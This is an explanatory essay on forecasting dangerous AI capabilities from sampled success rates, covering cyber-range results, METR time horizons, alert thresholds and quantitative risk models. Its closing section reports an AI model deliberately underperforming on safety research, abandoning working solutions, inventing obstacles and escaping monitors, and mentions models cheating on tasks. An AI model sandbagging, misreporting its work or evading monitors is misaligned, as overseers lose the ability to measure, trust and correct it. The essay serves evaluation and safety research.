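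A forecaster can't draw such a line for a single range. The average success rate over many tasks rises smoothly because the model can complete a few more tasks with each larger budget. The success rate on one long task stays at zero until the budget is large enough, so a line fitted to results from smaller budgets would predict zero at larger ones too.

Task length is a better guide to where that point lies. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task grew roughly as a power of the time a skilled human would take, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1. An hour-long task takes an agent millions of tokens. If it takes two million, a 20-hour task should take between 16 and 40 million, which fits the observed minimum of 30 million. AISI published this relationship only after the first completion, and individual tasks vary a lot around it. But it could help an evaluator choose a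 token limit for the next range, and it suggests that tests capped at 10 million tokens had little chance of showing a completion.

As the token budget grows, models complete more steps before they start completing whole ranges. AISI found that models were still gaining steps as the budget grew towards 100 million tokens, so even the averages in the table are probably too low. If a model has no completions but its step count is still rising at the largest budget tested, a larger budget might produce some. It is harder to estimate how large that budget would have to be, partly because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a forecast based on an older model's curve would tend to underestimate a new model's progress. AISI is working on ways to predict results at high budgets from cheaper runs.

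### From no completions to all of them on Zero Energy

By July 2026, the best models had little room left to improve on The Last Ones. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it, and NIST put the average for the most capable American models at 28.5 steps. AISI had said in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

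AISI meant Zero Energy to last longer, and spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

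| Model | Completions | 95% interval | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | 0% to 22%, if it had 12 attempts | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 76% to 100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 78% to 100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run doesn't count against the model because an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026).

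A dozen attempts are plenty here to show that the difference between Sol and GPT-6 Astra is too large for chance to explain. Even if Sol had only five attempts, the upper bound on its success rate would be 45%, far below the lower bound of 76% for GPT-6 Astra. The change also happened quickly, since Sol was already on AISI's charts in July and AISI was publishing tests of GPT-6 Astra by late September.

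Before the test, forecasters had evidence from Sol's near-complete runs on The Last Ones that the best models could carry out a long attack on a weak network. Those runs didn't show how the models would do without a planted route, and Sol's failures on Zero Energy, where EconoTimes says it was the control model, confirm that the two tasks are different. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the models that succeeded did so the first time AISI tested them, so there was apparently no series of earlier results on Zero Energy to extrapolate. Even AISI, which knew the range best, guessed wrong, and de Zoete wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

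Step counts may also be less useful on a range like Zero Energy. The Last Ones has a planned chain of steps, but on Zero Energy the models found routes that AISI hadn't built in. An evaluator can still record general signs of progress, such as control of another machine, but can't say in advance how many a successful attack will need. According to Constantin, AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which it hadn't seen on its ranges before. An evaluator couldn't have learned whether a model could do this by counting steps on The Last Ones.

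Sol may have been able to solve Zero Energy once in a thousand attempts. Knowing that would have given some warning, but a dozen attempts were too few to find out.

The intervals for the two Astra models cover only random variation between runs. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary user could get from them. Zero Energy had no active defenders. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and repeating the runs wouldn't correct for it. If Sol had the same extra access, the error can't explain why it failed where the others succeeded. But the runs don't show how often the Astra models would have succeeded from the intended starting point.

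## Trends across model generations and how much warning they give

A dozen attempts at Zero Energy with one OpenAI model gave no sign that the next model would succeed every time. Evaluators may get more warning by tracking many tasks over several years, because progress that looks sudden on one task can be fairly steady across a large set. The best-known trend of this kind is in the *time horizon*, a measure that the nonprofit evaluator METR introduced in March 2025. It measures success at harmless tasks, mostly in software, rather than unwanted outputs.

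### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. It pays professionals to attempt the tasks, and estimates the time where it has no reliable measurement. A model then makes several attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the length at which the curve gives a success rate of 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is not the time the model itself takes, which is usually much shorter. The human times also come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who already knows it.

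The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). In March 2025 it was about an hour. Progress has since sped up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR's update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

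The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by more than four months.

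The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon may not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less progress than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Even someone who knows the trend well can struggle to forecast with it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers 13 months of progress at the recent rate. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, though it comes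 from different tasks.

### Success rates on tasks far beyond the horizon

The fitted curve also gives a success rate for tasks much longer than the horizon, where success is rare. In an analysis from March 2026, METR (2026) put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time works out at about 1 hour 10 minutes. These two figures imply a β of about 0.59, so on a task ten times as long as the horizon the success rate should be

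1/(1 + 10^0.59) ≈ 20%.

That number depends on using a logistic curve. METR also tried a Weibull curve, which falls much faster for long tasks, and a Cauchy curve, which falls more slowly. The table shows what all three predict if they pass through the same 50% and 80% points.

| Task length | Weibull | Logistic | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the horizon (120 hours) | 12% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 times (1,200 hours) | 0.15% | 6% | 11% |
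| 1,000 times (12,000 hours) | one in 400 million | 1.6% | 8% |

When METR left out groups of tasks and predicted the results on them, the Weibull and logistic curves did about equally well. No task in that set was longer than 30 hours, so the data can't show which curve is right for very long tasks.

Results on very short tasks also affect the predicted success rate on long ones. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that should be trivial, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by flattening. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon nearly doubled. This change lowers the implied success rate at ten times the 50% horizon from 20% to about 10%, even though the results on long tasks are the same.

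These rates are also averages over different tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A predicted rate of 20% therefore doesn't show whether repeated attempts at a given task would help.

Because the curve averages over tasks, it also doesn't show how quickly a model will improve at any one of them. If Opus 4.6's curve kept its shape while the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a task with a success rate of 0.1% would take about five years to reach 50% on the logistic curve and about two years on the Weibull curve. But the average curve would look just as flat if the model went from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding at each task within a few months, at different times for different tasks, so an evaluator worried about one particular attack can't count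 on years of warning.

### How finer measurement buys time

Tracking the success rate on the same tasks over time gives a better estimate of warning time. The natural scale is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a straight-line trend on it makes small rates grow by a nearly constant factor and keeps the forecast below 100%. If the log-odds rise by v units a month, an evaluator who can measure rates ten times smaller can detect the ability about 2.3/v months earlier (ln(10)/v).

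The Remote Labor Index, for example, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The log-odds of success therefore rose by 3.3 in about 12.5 months, or 0.26 a month. If the same pace held at lower success rates, each tenfold reduction in the lowest rate that can be measured would add nearly nine months of warning.

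Two points can't show that a trend is a straight line, and a different curve through them gives a different answer. Under the law that Hu and colleagues used for model size, ln(−ln p) changes steadily, and an evaluator could apply that law to time instead. The table shows how much earlier an evaluator would have noticed the ability under each assumption.

| Smallest rate the evaluator can measure | Extra warning if log-odds rise steadily | Extra warning if ln(−ln p) falls steadily |
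|---|---|---|
| 0.25% instead of 2.5% | 8.8 months | 4.2 months |
| 0.025% instead of 0.25% | 8.7 months | 2.8 months |
| 0.0025% instead of 0.025% | 8.7 months | 2.1 months |

Under the second assumption, a thousandfold improvement in resolution adds nine months of warning in total instead of 26, and each further step adds less. With naive sampling, each row also takes ten times as many attempts as the one before. The first tenfold step therefore usually adds the most warning per attempt, and further steps are worthwhile mainly with a more efficient method.

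Scores rose much faster on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to work out unfamiliar environments. The best models scored under 1% in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. If these scores are treated as success rates, they rose by at least 5.5 log-odds units in about eight months. At that pace, being able to detect success rates a tenth as large would add little more than three months of warning.

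Even the three-month figure assumes steady growth. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, called the model "a meaningful step change" in solving new environments. If most of the rise came with one model, measuring its predecessor more precisely would have helped only if the predecessor already succeeded occasionally.

Progress may also speed up while an evaluator is tracking it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Remote Labor Index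 results come from the faster period, but another doubling of the pace would cut nine months of warning to about four and a half.

### Alert thresholds and safety margins

Developers try to get some of this warning from their safety frameworks, which set out levels of dangerous capability, tests for them and safeguards for each level. Many frameworks also set an earlier *alert threshold*, which prompts a closer examination before the model reaches the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro crossed one of these in Google's cyber tests.

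The interval between tests matters as much as the threshold. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and at least every three months. It also set a sixfold safety buffer, larger than the interval, so that a model wouldn't pass the dangerous level before the next test. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised these documents. The finetuning method of Snell and colleagues gave warning only when training compute was within a factor of 1.9 to 4.3 of the level at which an ability appeared, so some of the abilities they studied could have appeared between two such tests.

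The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) similarly requires developers to define levels of risk and add a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements after the test and for capabilities the tests fail to bring out. Developers also run lighter tests at set points, which they can define by time, compute or stage of development.

Neither kind of document specifies how large a margin should be in success rates, but it can be calculated from a trend. Suppose a developer considers a 10% success rate at some attack unacceptable, tests every six months and needs three months to add safeguards. The alert then has to come nine months before models reach 10%. If success rates rise as fast as they have on the Remote Labor Index, the alert threshold should be about 1%. If better prompts and tools could also raise the success rate tenfold after the test, the threshold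 should be about 0.1%. Showing that a model is below that takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

At ARC-AGI-3's pace, the threshold would be about 0.02%, or 0.002% after allowing for better tools. At the lower threshold, naive sampling would need around 150,000 attempts, which few evaluators could afford on a long task. Testing more often is much cheaper. If the developer tests every month and can add safeguards within another month, the alert needs to come only two months early, which raises the two thresholds to about 3% and 0.3%.

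### A theoretical model of testing

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a more general account of how tests fall behind. It places dangers on a single scale y, from mild to severe, where yₜ is the most severe danger a model is capable of at time t. The evaluator reports ŷ, the highest level at which the model passed a test. The model never passes a test above its true level, so any error in ŷ is an underestimate.

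How far it is likely to fall short depends on the *test sensitivity* r(y), which describes how well the available tests detect danger around level y. The probability that the reported level is at most ŷ is

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from ŷ to yₜ.

If the sensitivity is r everywhere, the report is too low by 1/r on average, provided yₜ is well above zero. The chance of noticing that a model has passed a threshold y* is 1 − exp(−r(yₜ − y*)). With r = 2, the average shortfall is half a unit, and the model has to be 1.5 units past the threshold before the evaluator has a 95% chance of noticing.

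If tests stop at some level, r is zero above it, and each further unit of capability adds one unit to the shortfall. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for much more severe dangers. In their terms, a test that can detect rare successes raises r just below the model's true level, where an ordinary test would record a failure.

The model helps explain how gaps in testing cause delays, but evaluators would struggle to estimate its inputs. Bova and colleagues say detection rates will usually be hard to measure accurately. The single scale of danger is also a strong simplification, since an AI model can be good at one kind of attack and poor at another. Bova and colleagues identify uncertainty about the pace of progress and competition between developers as the main reasons tests fall behind.

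### What risk models do with a success rate

A warning about capability doesn't say how much harm to expect. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, criticise safety frameworks for setting thresholds on capabilities rather than on risk. They contrast this with American aviation rules, which require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one per billion flight hours. For a given kind of attack, they calculate

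expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step. Experts give a range for each number, both for attackers with help from AI and for attackers without it, and a simulation combines the ranges into a distribution of possible harm.

Suppose 1,000 groups each make 100 attempts a year, and each success does $1 million of damage. With a success rate of 0.0001, the expected damage is $10 million a year. An evaluator who has seen 100 attempts all fail can't rule out a rate of almost 3%, which would mean about $3 billion a year. The other factors are uncertain too, but in this example uncertainty about the success rate alone spans a factor of 300.

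For now, the success rates in these risk models come mostly from expert judgement. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked security experts how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with help from AI. The experts saw the hardest task a hypothetical AI model could solve on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. Forecasters in another study had put the chance at 25% without AI. The experts raised it to 30–35% for the AI models of the time, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench.

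This was a pilot study with seven experts, who disagreed widely, and the researchers excluded two of them for misreading the question. It also measured something different from p. A group with a 25% chance of success on its own may benefit from a model that could never do the whole task, so a per-attempt rate near zero doesn't mean the model adds no risk.

### Better prompts, different tasks and models that hold back

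All these trends depend on how well the evaluator draws out a model's ability. METR tunes its tools on a small set of practice tasks before the main test, but users may later find better ones. In an illustration from AISI, a larger token budget raises a success rate from 5% to 30%. That is an increase of 2.1 in log-odds, or about eight months of progress at the pace of the Remote Labor Index. A developer who tests with a small budget could therefore lose most of a nine-month margin before anyone trains a new model.

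Benchmarks also differ from the work they are meant to represent. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own research work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is weaker because those horizons were estimated from a general capability index, not measured by METR. Still, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees.

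If real attacks are harder than benchmarks, as real research seems to be, models will succeed on the benchmarks first, which gives evaluators more warning. Evaluators can't rely on this for every hazard. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so models may be better at some dangerous tasks than their software results suggest.

The most troubling possibility is that a model does worse on purpose. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when described as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Astra's drop was associated with its ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI's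 monitors mostly missed it.

A gap of that size is about half a unit of log-odds, which would shorten the warning by two months at the pace of the Remote Labor Index. The gap could be larger on a test for a dangerous ability, where a model may object more strongly. It could also appear in one generation but not the one before, as it did here, and make a rising trend look flat. Finer measurement doesn't help if a capable model deliberately fails every time, because its measured success rate is then zero however many attempts the evaluator makes.

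Evaluators have other ways to check whether a model is holding back. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR had an AI system read GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. METR warned that this approach would need considerable work as models improved. OpenAI's own monitors failed a year later, which suggests that the warning was justified.
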